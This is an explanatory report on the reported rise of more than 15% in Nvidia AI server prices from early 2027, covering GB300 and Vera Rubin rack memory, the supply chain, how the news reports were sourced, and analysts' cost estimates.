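# The rise of more than 15% in Nvidia AI server prices from early 2027

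## What an Nvidia AI server is and who sets its price

In August 2026, contract server manufacturers told some of Nvidia's largest customers that prices for systems with its AI chips would rise by more than 15% in many cases, starting with shipments in early 2027. Bloomberg's report, which ran in Fortune as *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026), attributed the increase to the soaring cost of memory chips.

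Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. GPUs were first sold for video games and now train and run large AI models. The two product families in the news are each named after the ordinary processor (CPU) and the GPUs they combine. Grace Blackwell, whose current version is the GB300, combines the Grace CPU with Blackwell GPUs. The newer Vera Rubin, or VR200, combines the Vera CPU with Rubin GPUs. Its production shipments began in the summer of 2026, according to Nvidia's quarterly report to the US securities regulator (the 10-Q; NVIDIA, 2026). According to *Vera Rubin*, a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), most Blackwell GPUs go into rack-scale systems, in which a whole cabinet, or rack, of servers works as one computer. A rack usually holds 72 GPUs.

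### The parts of a rack

A GB300 rack is a little over two metres tall and 60 centimetres wide. Supermicro, which sells the rack, lists 18 compute trays and nine switch trays in its data sheet *SuperCluster GB300 NVL72* (2026). Each compute tray is a flat drawer with four GPUs and two CPUs, and the chips in the switch trays connect all 72 GPUs to one another. The Vera Rubin rack has much the same layout, with 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and 36 switch chips. The main change is inside the compute tray, where modules now plug into a central board without cables. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said when he presented the design in January 2026 that this cut the time to assemble a tray from two hours to five minutes.

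Each tray contains two kinds of memory, both forms of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of DRAM chips that sit beside the GPU in the same package; a Rubin GPU has eight stacks. The CPU uses LPDDR, a low-power DRAM also used in smartphones. In NVIDIA's specifications for the GB300 rack, the two have similar capacities, but the HBM transfers up to 576 terabytes a second and the LPDDR 14. The GPUs need the faster memory to keep their calculating units busy. The LPDDR holds some of the data that does not fit in the HBM, such as the intermediate results that a language model stores while it works through a long text.

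For the Vera Rubin rack NVIDIA gives each GPU 288 GB of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, so that the rack has

72 × 288 GB = 20,736 GB, or about 20.7 TB.

The GB300 has the same amount of memory, but it uses the previous generation, HBM3e. Nvidia lists the GB300's total as 20 TB, probably because only 278 GB per GPU is usable. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives the 278 GB figure.

The CPU memory has grown. Every Vera CPU has eight sockets for SOCAMMs, small removable modules of LPDDR. Chu and colleagues list modules of 128 GB and 192 GB. With the larger ones, a CPU has 1,536 GB and the rack about 55 TB. (Nvidia rounds to 1.5 TB per CPU and gives "up to 54 TB" for the rack.) Few racks may ever ship with that much. In June 2026 the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce reported in *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration, Highlighting Persistent LPDRAM Supply Constraints* (2026)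 that Nvidia had decided to halve the SOCAMM capacity. A July article by the firm's news service, *NVIDIA Reportedly Halves Vera Rubin SOCAMM Capacity* (2026), cited an analyst's figures of 96 GB per module and about 28 TB per rack, with the HBM unchanged.

| Memory per rack | GB300 | Vera Rubin, largest modules | Vera Rubin, halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM beside the GPUs | 20.7 TB | 20.7 TB | 20.7 TB |
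| LPDDR beside the CPUs | 17.3 TB | 55.3 TB | 27.6 TB |
| Together | 38.0 TB | 76.0 TB | 48.4 TB |

These figures are sums over the parts, so they are slightly higher than Nvidia's rounded ones. Based on these figures, price quotes for "a Vera Rubin rack" from the spring and autumn of 2026 may be for machines with quite different amounts of memory.

The remaining parts matter less for the price rise, though some also contain memory. Each Vera Rubin tray has eight ConnectX-9 network cards, two for every GPU, which connect the rack to other racks. Nvidia's reference design also includes a BlueField-4 in each tray, a processor that handles traffic with the rest of the data centre and has 128 GB of LPDDR and a 512 GB solid-state drive. Each tray has four slots for solid-state drives, or 72 per rack.

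The GB300 rack draws 132 to 140 kilowatts through eight power shelves and is cooled by liquid. Supermicro offers three kinds of cooling unit for it: one inside the rack, one that serves up to eight racks, and one for buildings without a water supply for cooling. A Rubin GPU can draw up to 2,300 watts, compared with 1,400 for the GPU in the GB300. At the highest setting, the 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack alone need about 166 kilowatts.

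### From the memory maker to the AI developer

Money for a rack passes through at least four sales, starting with the sale of memory. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, and all three supply Nvidia, according to its annual report for fiscal 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). Nvidia has no chip factories, so it hires Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung to produce its processors, and firms such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet to assemble, test and package the final products. When supplies are short, it may pay premiums, put down deposits or place orders well ahead that it can't cancel.

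In the second sale, Nvidia supplies chips, boards or whole trays to a company that builds them into working racks. Some of these companies, such as Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro, sell servers under their own brands. Others are contract builders, which assemble servers to order for large data centre operators. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* lists Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn, Inventec, Compal and Pegatron among the companies in full-scale production of Vera Rubin systems. Foxconn is Hon Hai's trading name, so the same group assembles products for Nvidia and builds servers from them.

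The third sale is from the builder to a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta or Oracle. Nvidia's sales to Taiwanese companies give an idea of how much passes along this route, because most of the contract builders are based in Taiwan. In the quarter to 26 July 2026, direct customers with headquarters there accounted for $27.0 billion of Nvidia's $96.2 billion of revenue. Nvidia estimated in *Segment Information*, a note to its annual report, that 76% of its fiscal 2026 data centre revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

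Finally, the hyperscaler uses the servers for its own products or rents them, often by the GPU-hour, to companies that develop AI models.

Nvidia's direct and indirect customers both include cloud companies and AI developers. Some direct customers buy the Nvidia parts themselves and hire an integrator to complete the build, so the builder's quotation covers only part of what a rack costs them. Under agreements it introduced in mid-2026, Nvidia also commits to rent capacity from smaller cloud companies that buy its systems, typically for six years, unless those companies find customers who pay more.

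The companies in this chain differ widely in how much of a cost increase they can absorb. Gross margin is the share of sales left after the cost of making the goods. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to 25 October 2026, while the large contract builders typically have single-digit margins. A builder with a 6% margin spends $94 to make $100 of servers. If its costs rise by 10%, it spends $103.40 and loses money on each sale until it raises its price. Nvidia spends about $25 on every $100 of sales, so it would still keep $72.50 after the same 10% rise. A builder that announces a 15% price increase is therefore very probably passing on higher costs from its suppliers.

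The builders' role may be shrinking further. Tom's Hardware reported a J.P. Morgan forecast that, from VR200 onwards, Nvidia would deliver finished compute trays with processors, cooling and connections in place. Previously, builders and hyperscalers could design their own boards and cooling. The change would leave builders little design work and shift some of their margin to Nvidia. The forecast was unofficial. According to TrendForce (2025), when an analyst raised the matter on Wistron's November 2025 earnings call, the company said it continued to handle the work and that the change had no major impact. After Nvidia presented the design, however, Chu and colleagues found that it gave Nvidia more control over the rack than in the Blackwell generation and left hyperscalers much less to customise.

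### Who buys the memory

If Nvidia buys the memory that goes into the servers, the price increase most likely starts with Nvidia. Builders that bought the memory themselves could raise their quotes without Nvidia changing its own prices.

The price of an Nvidia GPU almost certainly includes its HBM, because the stacks are inside the GPU package and nobody further down the chain could add them. A builder that buys a Rubin GPU gets 288 GB of HBM4 with it, and Nvidia sets a single price for the whole package.

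It is harder to establish who buys the LPDDR. SOCAMMs sit in sockets, so a builder could in principle buy the modules and fit them, as server makers have long done with ordinary memory. Nvidia's annual report confirms that the company buys memory but does not separate the kinds. The best evidence is TrendForce's June report, in which Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron allot LPDDR for 2027 to Nvidia by name. The allotment covers only about 60% of Nvidia's estimated needs, and Nvidia responds by cutting the capacity of each module. This suggests that Nvidia is the buyer, since it receives the memory and decides how to spread it over its products. Consistent with this, Huang told reporters in Seoul the same month that the Vera CPU would use SK Hynix memory and that the two companies were preparing for a "very, very large" second half and following year, according to another Bloomberg report in Fortune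 (2026). SemiAnalysis also lists the SOCAMMs under Nvidia's own content in the tray.

None of this quite rules out Nvidia negotiating the supply and the builder paying the invoice. This uncertainty hardly applies to the older Grace Blackwell boards, because their LPDDR is not in sockets and comes with the board.

Storage and part of the networking may not come from Nvidia. Chu and colleagues expect most hyperscalers to replace the BlueField-4 with their own network module or a plain ConnectX-9, which is cheaper. The builder or its customer probably fills the drive slots, since Nvidia's description of its manufacturing lists three suppliers of memory but none of solid-state drives. If so, higher prices for the flash memory in those drives would raise a builder's quotation without passing through Nvidia. But most of the DRAM in a rack very likely reaches the builder as part of something it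 buys from Nvidia. The notices of August 2026 also suggest this, since Bloomberg reported that the size of the increase varied with the chip generation and the memory configuration.

### Prices, costs and Nvidia's calendar

Large buyers such as Nvidia mostly pay contract prices for memory, which they agree with the maker for a quarter or longer. Smaller lots sell at the spot price, which changes daily. The two prices can diverge for months, and a rise in contract prices raises the cost of a server only as new contracts replace old ones. Chu and colleagues noted in February 2026 that long-term contracts fixed the price of HBM more firmly than that of conventional DRAM, whose price had risen sharply.

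A bill of materials is the total cost of the parts in a system, before the seller's margin. *VR NVL72 BoM + Power*, which SemiAnalysis sells, covers the Vera Rubin rack and has six groups: the compute modules with their processors and memory, the switches, the tray and rack structure, the cooling, the circuit boards and their materials, and the power supply. Nvidia's bill counts a GPU at the cost of its silicon, HBM and packaging, while the builder's bill counts it at Nvidia's selling price, which is several times higher. Memory is therefore a much smaller share of the builder's total.

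Pass-through is the part of a cost increase that a seller adds to its own price. Take again a product that costs Nvidia $25 and sells for $100, and suppose more expensive memory adds $2.50 to the cost. If Nvidia raises the price by exactly $2.50, to $102.50, its profit per unit stays at $75 and its gross margin falls to about 73%. To keep the margin at 75%, it would have to charge $110. The same increase in memory costs can therefore lead to a price rise of 2.5% or 10%, depending on whether Nvidia protects its profit per unit or its gross margin.

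Nvidia's financial year ends on the last Sunday in January and is numbered by the year in which it ends. Fiscal 2027 has 53 weeks and runs to 31 January 2027. Systems that ship in January at the new prices will count towards the fourth quarter of fiscal 2027, and those that ship from 1 February to 2 May towards the first quarter of fiscal 2028.

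## What the press reports say and how they are sourced

Almost everything known about the size of the price rise goes back to two news reports from 22 August 2026, one by Bloomberg and the other by The Information, a US technology news site for subscribers. Both relied on unnamed people.

### The two reports

In their Bloomberg report, Brody Ford and Ian King described their sources as people familiar with the process who wanted to stay anonymous because the communications were not yet public. The sources could work for a builder, a cloud company or Nvidia. In the version published in Fortune, the increases affect systems "including" those with Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so other Nvidia servers may become more expensive too.

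The link to memory costs comes mostly from the journalists. Their opening sentence mentions the price increase alongside soaring memory costs, and they later call the increase a sign of the memory makers' leverage, but they attribute neither statement to the people they spoke to. Those people said that the increase depends on the chip generation and the memory configuration. This fits the memory explanation well, but memory may not account for the whole increase.

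Phoebe Liu covered the story for The Information. A French summary of her article, Le Fil IA's *Les prix des puces IA Nvidia vont augmenter d'environ 17%* (2026), attributes the figure of about 17% to two people whose companies had heard from server makers, so these companies were probably buyers. The summary also mentions an estimate of at least $5 billion in extra cost for a one-gigawatt data centre. Liu discussed the increase on a video programme from The Information on 24 August, in a segment whose title also includes the 17% figure.

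Liu already had contacts in this market. For an earlier newsletter, *Why GPU Server Prices Are Unpredictable*, she talked to companies that sell server racks and to executives at cloud providers, according to The Information. Rack sellers and cloud executives are among the most likely to see a builder's notice.

| | Bloomberg | The Information |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the rise | More than 15% "in many cases" | About 17% |
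| Systems | Servers with Nvidia AI chips, including Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Some flagship systems, mainly GB300 and VR200 |
| Timing | Shipments early in 2027 | Deliveries in 2027 |
| Sources | Unnamed people, number not given | Two unnamed people at companies that server makers had informed |
| Who gave notice | Contract builders | Server makers |

The two percentages are compatible. Bloomberg reported a rise of more than 15% in many cases, which implies that some customers or configurations will see a smaller one. The Information reported a rise of about 17% for particular systems. A 17% rise for a typical GB300 or VR200 rack would be consistent with both reports.

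The dollar increase depends more on the price of a rack, which is uncertain, than on whether the rise is 15% or 17%. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* cited an estimate by DigiTimes, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, of up to $8.8 million for a Vera Rubin rack. At that price, a 15% rise is $1.32 million and a 17% rise is about $1.50 million. At half that price, a 17% rise is about $750,000.

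Bloomberg probably published its story a few hours before The Information. Reuters had summarised Bloomberg's story by 19:20 UTC, going by the copy on the website of the Singapore broadcaster CNA. The Information's article had probably not been out for long when Le Fil IA posted a summary of it at 23:45 UTC, because Le Fil IA updates its site eight times a day. The Information still very likely did its own reporting, since it gave a different figure, named the chip versions more exactly and described its sources differently.

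The two reports were therefore produced independently, but they are less independent as evidence because they seem to describe the same round of notices. Their sources may have heard from the same builder, and one person may have talked to both newsrooms. The reports are good evidence that builders sent out notices with increases in this range, but weaker evidence that the increases are typical, since a few large customers of one or two builders could account for everything in both.

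### Who notified whom

Many outlets wrote that Nvidia had told its customers about the increase. Morganbesser (2026) wrote this in both the headline and the text of a short item for the news site Semafor, *Nvidia says it's raising some prices more than 15%*. ThePrint ran Bloomberg's text under the headline *Chip costs soaring, Nvidia notifies customers about 15% hike in server prices* (2026), which the text contradicts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* opened by reporting that Nvidia had told its customers, but a few sentences later reported that the builders had told them.

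Bloomberg's wording probably contributed to the confusion. Its headline, "Nvidia customers notified", omits who notified them, and the article first mentions the builders in its third paragraph. The Next Web's *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (2026) correctly reported that the warnings came through "the middlemen". The Information's article agrees with Bloomberg's on who gave the warnings, and its web address contains the words "server makers tell customers".

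The difference matters because a builder's quotation may also cover parts from other companies. Suppose that Nvidia's products make up 80% of what a customer pays for a rack. If the price of the rack rises by 17% and everything else in it costs the same as before, Nvidia's products must have gone up by

17% ÷ 0.80 = 21.25%.

Suppose the other 20% of the rack, which includes the solid-state drives, becomes 40% more expensive. This adds 8 percentage points to the price of the rack. Nvidia's products then account for the remaining 9 points, so their prices need to rise by only 11.25%. The same notice from a builder is thus consistent with very different decisions by Nvidia. Headlines about a 17% rise in "chip prices", including the one The Information used for its own video programme, are imprecise for the same reason.

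Nvidia is raising its own prices as well. On the *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held four days after the two reports, chief financial officer Colette Kress referred to "executed price increases" that take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, which starts in February 2027. She did not give a percentage. The headlines were therefore right that Nvidia is charging more, although neither original report had described an announcement by Nvidia. The date fits Bloomberg's "early next year" and suggests that systems Nvidia ships in January may still be sold at the old prices.

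Most articles about the increase repeat Bloomberg's reporting, so their large number adds little to the evidence. Some figures were taken from secondhand reports. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Eyes More Than 15% Price Hikes for Vera Rubin* (2026), for example, took the $5 billion estimate from the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, which had taken it from The Information. Other articles claimed more than their source did. The Next Web wrote that the increases would reach "every buyer", including the AI data centres that the European Union plans to support with public money, but Bloomberg had reported only on some of Nvidia's biggest customers.

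### What nobody has disclosed

*Nvidia Told Major Customers AI Systems Will Cost 15% More* (2026), an article on the small technology site Novaknown, noted the day after the reports that there was no public list price, standard configuration, customer contract or breakdown of the increase. Each of these gaps limits how the percentages can be used.

Without a base price, it isn't clear what the 15% or 17% increase is measured from. Server prices had already risen so quickly in the months before Liu's newsletter that cloud providers found it hard to plan their budgets. A 17% rise over an August quotation would come on top of those increases, while a 17% rise over a spring quotation might include some of them. If the earlier quotation was for a Vera Rubin rack with the full CPU memory and the new one is for a rack with half as much, the increase for an identical rack would be more than 17%.

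It is also unknown whether the increase covers orders that customers have already placed, which are large. Kress said on the August call that every major hyperscaler had already sent purchase orders for Vera Rubin, and that Amazon's cloud division would deploy another two million Nvidia GPUs between that quarter and the second quarter of fiscal 2029, which ends in mid-2028. If orders like these fix the price, the increase will apply mainly to new business and show up slowly, but if they let the seller adjust the price until delivery, it will apply to most of what ships from February. Both reports go by the date of shipment or delivery, which points slightly towards the second possibility, since a seller that wanted to spare existing orders would more naturally go by the date of the order. This is weak evidence about the contract terms, however, because it relies on a journalist's paraphrase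 of a notice.

The builders are anonymous. Bloomberg mentions Microsoft, Google and Oracle as examples of the operators that such builders work for, but it does not explicitly say that all three received a notice, and it includes no comment from them. It is also unclear how much prices will rise for smaller cloud companies and for businesses that buy from brands such as Dell or HPE. They might pay a similar increase, or a larger one if they have less bargaining power than a hyperscaler.

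Bloomberg reports when the new prices will start but not how long they will last. Server builders could hold them for all of 2027 or revise them each quarter as memory contracts change.

### How much weight the sources can bear

Nvidia did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment. Reuters could not immediately verify the report or get a response from Nvidia, according to its text in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. This is little evidence for or against the report, because Reuters was trying to confirm a confidential business matter within hours on a Saturday. Channel Insider's *Nvidia AI Server Prices Reportedly Set to Rise More Than 15%* (2026) noted that Nvidia had still not publicly confirmed the increases by Monday, 24 August. Kress made her remark that Wednesday.

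Anonymous sources are most reliable on simple facts that many people could know. Staff at several builders and several of the world's largest companies would have seen or heard about such notices, so an invented story would have been easy to contradict. Two newsrooms also found people who described much the same thing. Together with Nvidia's own reference to price increases, this leaves little doubt that builders announced higher prices for early 2027.

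The sources are less reliable on the size of the increase across the market. The Information had two sources, and Bloomberg did not disclose how many it had. People who received an unusually large increase may also be more willing to talk to a reporter than people who received a small one, which would push the published figures up. Some sources also have an interest in the story. A cloud company about to raise its own prices benefits if its customers have already read that servers cost more, and a builder may want buyers to expect an increase before negotiations begin. There is no sign that this happened here, but readers cannot check because the sources are anonymous.

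Final prices may also differ from those in the notices. Hyperscalers buy in very large quantities and may negotiate a smaller increase, or accept the increase in return for earlier delivery. If they negotiate it down, the average increase on invoices would be lower than the one in the notices. It could also be higher if memory costs rise further before the systems ship and the builders send new quotations.

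People on the buying side are even less able to explain a price increase. They know what their builder told them, and the builder knows what its suppliers charge, but neither sees how Nvidia sets its prices. Bloomberg called the increase evidence of Nvidia's "inability" to absorb higher costs, but its sources could hardly have known whether Nvidia was unable to absorb them or chose not to. Nvidia's gross margin left it some room to absorb them.

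No outlet appears to have published a revised or confirmed percentage between the end of August and early December 2026. The two figures from 22 August are therefore still the best direct evidence of the increase, although both describe price quotes made months before the first affected systems were due to ship.

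## Estimates of what a rack costs to make

Nvidia publishes neither the price of a rack nor the cost of its parts. Judging whether memory could raise the price by 17% therefore depends on estimates by analysts at banks and brokers, who count the parts, price each one and add up the total. Their notes go to paying clients, so most of the figures became public through news articles and copies of single tables. The totals differ widely, mainly because some analysts use what Nvidia's chips cost the company and others use what it charges for them.

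### Morgan Stanley's breakdown

The most detailed public breakdown is one Morgan Stanley sent to clients on 20 May 2026. It puts a GB300 rack at $3.99 million and a Vera Rubin rack at $7.80 million. The fullest copy is in stock-llm-wiki's *VR200 Vera Rubin NVL72 機櫃 BOM 全拆解與 ODM 供應鏈格局* (2026), a Chinese-language compilation for investors in Taiwanese suppliers. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* gives the same totals for the Vera Rubin rack and its memory.

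| Part | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| 72 GPUs | $2,520,000 | $3,960,000 |
| 36 CPUs | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| Memory | $373,939 | $2,001,600 |
| Switch and network chips | $325,800 | $720,000 |
| Circuit boards, substrates, capacitors | $47,790 | $141,390 |
| Cooling and power supply | $122,210 | $148,080 |
| Rack assembly | $22,400 | $28,800 |
| Other | $402,412 | $623,278 |
| Total | $3,994,551 | $7,803,148 |

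The total counts each Rubin GPU at $55,000, an estimate of Nvidia's selling price that is about six times what UBS thinks the GPU costs to make. The total is therefore roughly what a builder's customer pays for a rack, although *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* (Mujtaba) and other articles presented it as Nvidia's own bill of materials.

GPUs make up 63% of the GB300 total and 51% of the Vera Rubin total. These shares are probably the source of a remark that circulated after the August reports. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA is reportedly hiking AI server prices by more than 15%*, Morgan Stanley's analysts noted that GPUs once accounted for more than 80% of the cost of an AI server and now account for closer to half. The 80% must refer to older servers or to a narrower count of parts, since the bank puts the GPU share at about 65% for the GB200, the first Grace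 Blackwell rack. The GPU share falls from the GB300 to the Vera Rubin rack even though spending on GPUs rises by 57%. Spending on memory rises more than fivefold and accounts for 43% of the difference between the two totals.

The contents of the memory line are less clear. Mujtaba took it to cover both HBM and LPDDR. Zafar (2026), in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*, wrote that it covers only memory outside the GPU. Zafar is almost certainly right, because the price of a GPU includes its HBM and the copied table labels the line "SOCAMM". But $2.0 million is a lot for LPDDR alone. Tom's Hardware calculated that the LPDDR would cost $408,000 to $540,000 at $8 to $10 per gigabyte, and suggested that flash drives worth $1 million or more, along with Nvidia's markup, could account for the difference.

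The Chinese compilation has a simpler explanation, which is that Morgan Stanley assumed Nvidia buys the modules and resells them at a gross margin of about 70%. With the largest modules, a rack has 55,296 GB of LPDDR, so

$2,001,600 ÷ 55,296 GB = $36.20 per GB,
$36.20 × 30% = $10.86 per GB.

The second figure is very close to the market contract price of $10.63 that Chu and colleagues gave in February. The markup therefore accounts for the whole line, even with no flash memory included. With that markup, about $1.4 million of the $2.0 million is Nvidia's gross profit and $0.6 million goes to the memory makers. Morgan Stanley estimated that the rack would cost about $6.7 million if hyperscalers bought the modules themselves.

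In Morgan Stanley's breakdown, the builder's own work accounts for $149,646, or 1.9%, of the Vera Rubin total. A 17% increase in the price of a $7 million rack adds about eight times that amount.

### The same parts at production cost

According to *英伟达Kyber机柜显露真容 内存总量飙升至340.4TB 造价或高达4160万美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 中华网, UBS estimated that it costs Nvidia $9,247 to make a Rubin GPU with its HBM4 and $20,059 to make a Vera CPU with its SOCAMMs. Without memory, the CPU's estimated cost is $704.

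| Part | Production cost (UBS) | Selling price (Morgan Stanley) |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU with HBM4 | $9,247 | $55,000 |
| Vera CPU without memory | $704 | $5,000 |
| LPDDR for one Vera CPU | $19,355 | $55,600 |
| All of these for one rack | $1.39 million | $6.14 million |

Together, the two estimates imply a gross margin of about 77% on these parts. Nvidia's reported margin for the whole company is close to 75%, so the two banks' figures are at least compatible.

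In the UBS figures, LPDDR makes up half of the $1.39 million, before counting any HBM. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* reported a separate estimate that memory accounts for about 62% of the cost of the board that carries one Vera CPU and two Rubin GPUs, up from about 53% for Grace Blackwell. Memory can therefore be a quarter of what a customer pays for a rack and well over half of what Nvidia spends on its main components.

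### Estimates of the rack price

On 8 June, Bernstein, another research firm, published an estimate of $9.1 million for a Vera Rubin rack, higher than Morgan Stanley's. It argued that lower figures relied on outdated memory prices. HBM4 cost about $16.60 per gigabyte at the time, but Bernstein expected it to cost $53 in 2027, when the racks would ship in volume, and thought Nvidia would pass the increase on to customers.

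*英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, itemizes Bernstein's estimate. Bernstein used the same $55,000 per GPU as Morgan Stanley, but put memory and storage at $3.2 million: $1.09 million for HBM4, $0.8 million for LPDDR and $1.28 million for solid-state drives. At older prices, the memory and storage would have cost about $2 million.

The estimate has two weak points. If the $55,000 already includes HBM, as it seems to in Morgan Stanley's table, Bernstein may have counted some of the HBM twice. The HBM forecast also explains only part of the difference from earlier estimates, since

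20,736 GB × ($53.00 − $16.60) = $755,000,

while Bernstein's total is $1.3 million above Morgan Stanley's. Even so, the forecast came remarkably close to the increase reported in August. Morgan Stanley's $7.80 million plus 17% is $9.13 million. Two and a half months before the notices became public, Bernstein had expected memory to push the price of a rack to almost exactly that level. This is partly luck, given how differently the two firms counted storage and HBM.

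Calculations about the August increase usually start from a lower price. *英伟达AI服务器将涨价15%！1GW数据中心成本激增50亿美元* (衡宇, 2026), which drew on The Information's report, put a Vera Rubin rack at about $7 million before the increase and $8 million after it. The $7 million is a reasonable round number, if slightly low. It is below Morgan Stanley's main estimate but above its figure for a rack whose buyer supplies the CPU memory.

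Bernstein's $9.1 million estimate already includes the memory prices expected for 2027, so adding 17% to it would be a mistake. A 17% increase on Morgan Stanley's $3.99 million estimate for a GB300 rack is about $680,000.

### The 29% figure

TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halves Vera Rubin SOCAMM Capacity as Memory Costs Near 29%* (2026) attributed another estimate to the Chinese broker GF Securities. In that estimate, memory would make up about $0.61 million of a rack's $2.1 million bill of materials, or around 29%, compared with the 20% that Nvidia prefers.

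These numbers can't all be right, because the same article gives GF's estimate for the LPDDR alone as about $1.2 million, which is 57% of $2.1 million. TrendForce's source was Zafar (2026), in *NVIDIA Trims Vera Rubin Memory as HBM4 Prices Threaten to Eat 29%*, who in turn relied on a summary of GF's note posted on X. Zafar's sentence is ambiguous. It can also mean that memory costs $2.1 million and that this is 29% of the total, in which case the rack costs

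$2.1 million ÷ 0.29 = $7.2 million.

This reading is very likely correct. It gives a rack price near the other estimates and leaves $0.9 million for HBM4 and any other memory in the count. It also fits the 20% target, since halving the LPDDR would reduce memory to about 22% of the total, and cutting the LPDDR to a quarter would reduce it to about 19%. If this reading is correct, GF's total must count Nvidia's processors at their selling price, as Morgan Stanley's does. Zafar did not say who preferred the 20%, and the attribution to Nvidia appears only in TrendForce's version.

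GF's figure for LPDDR is still the highest of the estimates that don't openly include a markup:

| Estimate (2026) | LPDDR per GB | Full Vera Rubin rack |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues, price for Nvidia, February | $6.77 | $0.37 million |
| Chu and colleagues, market contract price, February | $10.63 | $0.59 million |
| Bernstein, June | about $14.50 | $0.80 million |
| GF Securities, July | about $21 | $1.2 million |
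| UBS, August | about $12.60 | $0.70 million |

The last three prices per gigabyte are the rack or CPU figures divided by the full memory capacity. The estimates differ partly because prices rose between February and August. GF may also have included some of Nvidia's margin or used prices expected for 2027, which would explain why its figure is so far above the one UBS gave a few weeks later.

### The reported cut in CPU memory

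According to Nutty's *Why NVIDIA Halved the Middle Memory* (2026), SemiAnalysis was the first to report, on 4 June, that Nvidia would halve the CPU memory in Vera Rubin racks to about 28 TB. TrendForce and the trade outlet The Elec reported the same within days, and GF included the change in its July note.

Neither Nvidia nor the memory makers had confirmed the cut when Nutty wrote in mid-June. An NVIDIA product brief lists 54 TB, but this may only be the maximum. Nvidia does revise its specifications. Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that in October the company lowered the bandwidth targets for Vera Rubin's memory and interconnect. Many racks will likely ship with the smaller modules, since several research firms describe the same change, but the claim still rests on reports about Nvidia's supply chain.

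The saving from halving a rack's LPDDR depends on whose prices one uses. GF estimated that the LPDDR would then cost $586,000 instead of about $1.2 million, or $293,000 if Nvidia cut it to a quarter. At UBS's production costs, halving it saves Nvidia about $350,000 per rack. At Morgan Stanley's resale price, the customer would pay $1.0 million less. According to a subheading in Zafar's July article, the cut reduces rack costs by nearly 50%, but only the LPDDR cost falls by half. GF's estimated saving from halving the LPDDR is about 8% of a $7.2 million rack.

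Cost may not be the main reason for the change. TrendForce called it a compromise forced by limited supply and did not expect Nvidia to buy less memory overall. Smaller modules let Nvidia equip more Vera CPUs, including those it plans to sell in separate racks without GPUs. Bernstein had already suggested that Nvidia might ship racks with less memory by default and let customers add more later at the prices of that time. The sockets make this possible. Micron has developed a 256 GB module, which would give a CPU 2 TB, according to Futurum's *Can Micron's Modular Memory Upgrade Help NVIDIA's CPUs Outperform?*.

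The loss of performance depends on the workload. Chu and colleagues explain that a language model's stored intermediate results, known as the KV cache, grow in proportion to the length of the text and the number of requests running in parallel. The HBM soon fills up, especially when a model has to keep long conversations while it waits for a user or a software tool. The cut leaves 384 GB of LPDDR per GPU for the overflow, instead of 768 GB. If each waiting conversation took up 4 GB, each GPU would have room for 96 of them instead of 192. The rack would have to move the rest to slower storage or recalculate the results when the user came back.

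Workloads that fit in HBM should lose little performance, since HBM capacity stays the same. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Reportedly Cuts Vera Rubin Memory Capacity as HBM4 Costs Rise* likewise suggests that cutting CPU memory may have a smaller effect on the rack's main AI performance. No published test appears to compare the two configurations.

The cut could also hide part of the price increase. Suppose a customer was quoted $7.80 million in May for a rack with full memory and is now quoted 17% more, or $9.13 million, for a rack with half the LPDDR. At Morgan Stanley's prices, the rack with half the LPDDR would have cost $6.80 million in May, so its price has risen 34%.

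### How much memory prices would have to rise

For a $7 million rack, the 17% increase is $1.19 million. How much memory prices must rise to produce it depends on what the memory cost before and on the gross margin that Nvidia earns on the added cost:

price increase = memory cost × percentage rise in memory prices ÷ (1 − gross margin).

In TrendForce's version of the GF estimate, a rack contains $0.61 million of memory. If Nvidia passes on the added memory cost dollar for dollar, with no margin, memory prices would have to rise by 195%, to nearly three times their earlier level, to account for the increase in the rack's price. With a 75% margin on the added cost, a 49% rise would be enough.

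However, the $0.61 million figure probably rests on a misreading. A better starting point is UBS's LPDDR cost of $0.70 million plus $0.34 million for HBM4, based on the $16.60 per gigabyte that Bernstein gave for mid-2026.

| Memory cost per rack before the increase | Rise needed, dollar for dollar | Rise needed at a 75% margin |
|---|---|---|
| $0.61 million (29% of $2.1 million, TrendForce) | 195% | 49% |
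| $0.69 million (UBS and Bernstein, half the LPDDR) | 172% | 43% |
| $1.04 million (UBS and Bernstein, full LPDDR) | 114% | 29% |
| $2.1 million (GF's likely meaning) | 57% | 14% |

The last row is a poor guide to Nvidia's costs. At a 75% margin, memory that cost Nvidia $2.1 million would sell for $8.4 million, more than the price of the whole rack. Either GF's figure includes some markup, or Nvidia earns a much lower margin on memory than on its other products. The third row is the most plausible estimate for a rack with full memory, and the second row for one with the smaller modules.

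The margin affects the result most, changing it by a factor of four. The cost of the memory changes it by a factor of up to 3.4, while using $7.8 million for the rack instead of $7 million changes it by only 11%.

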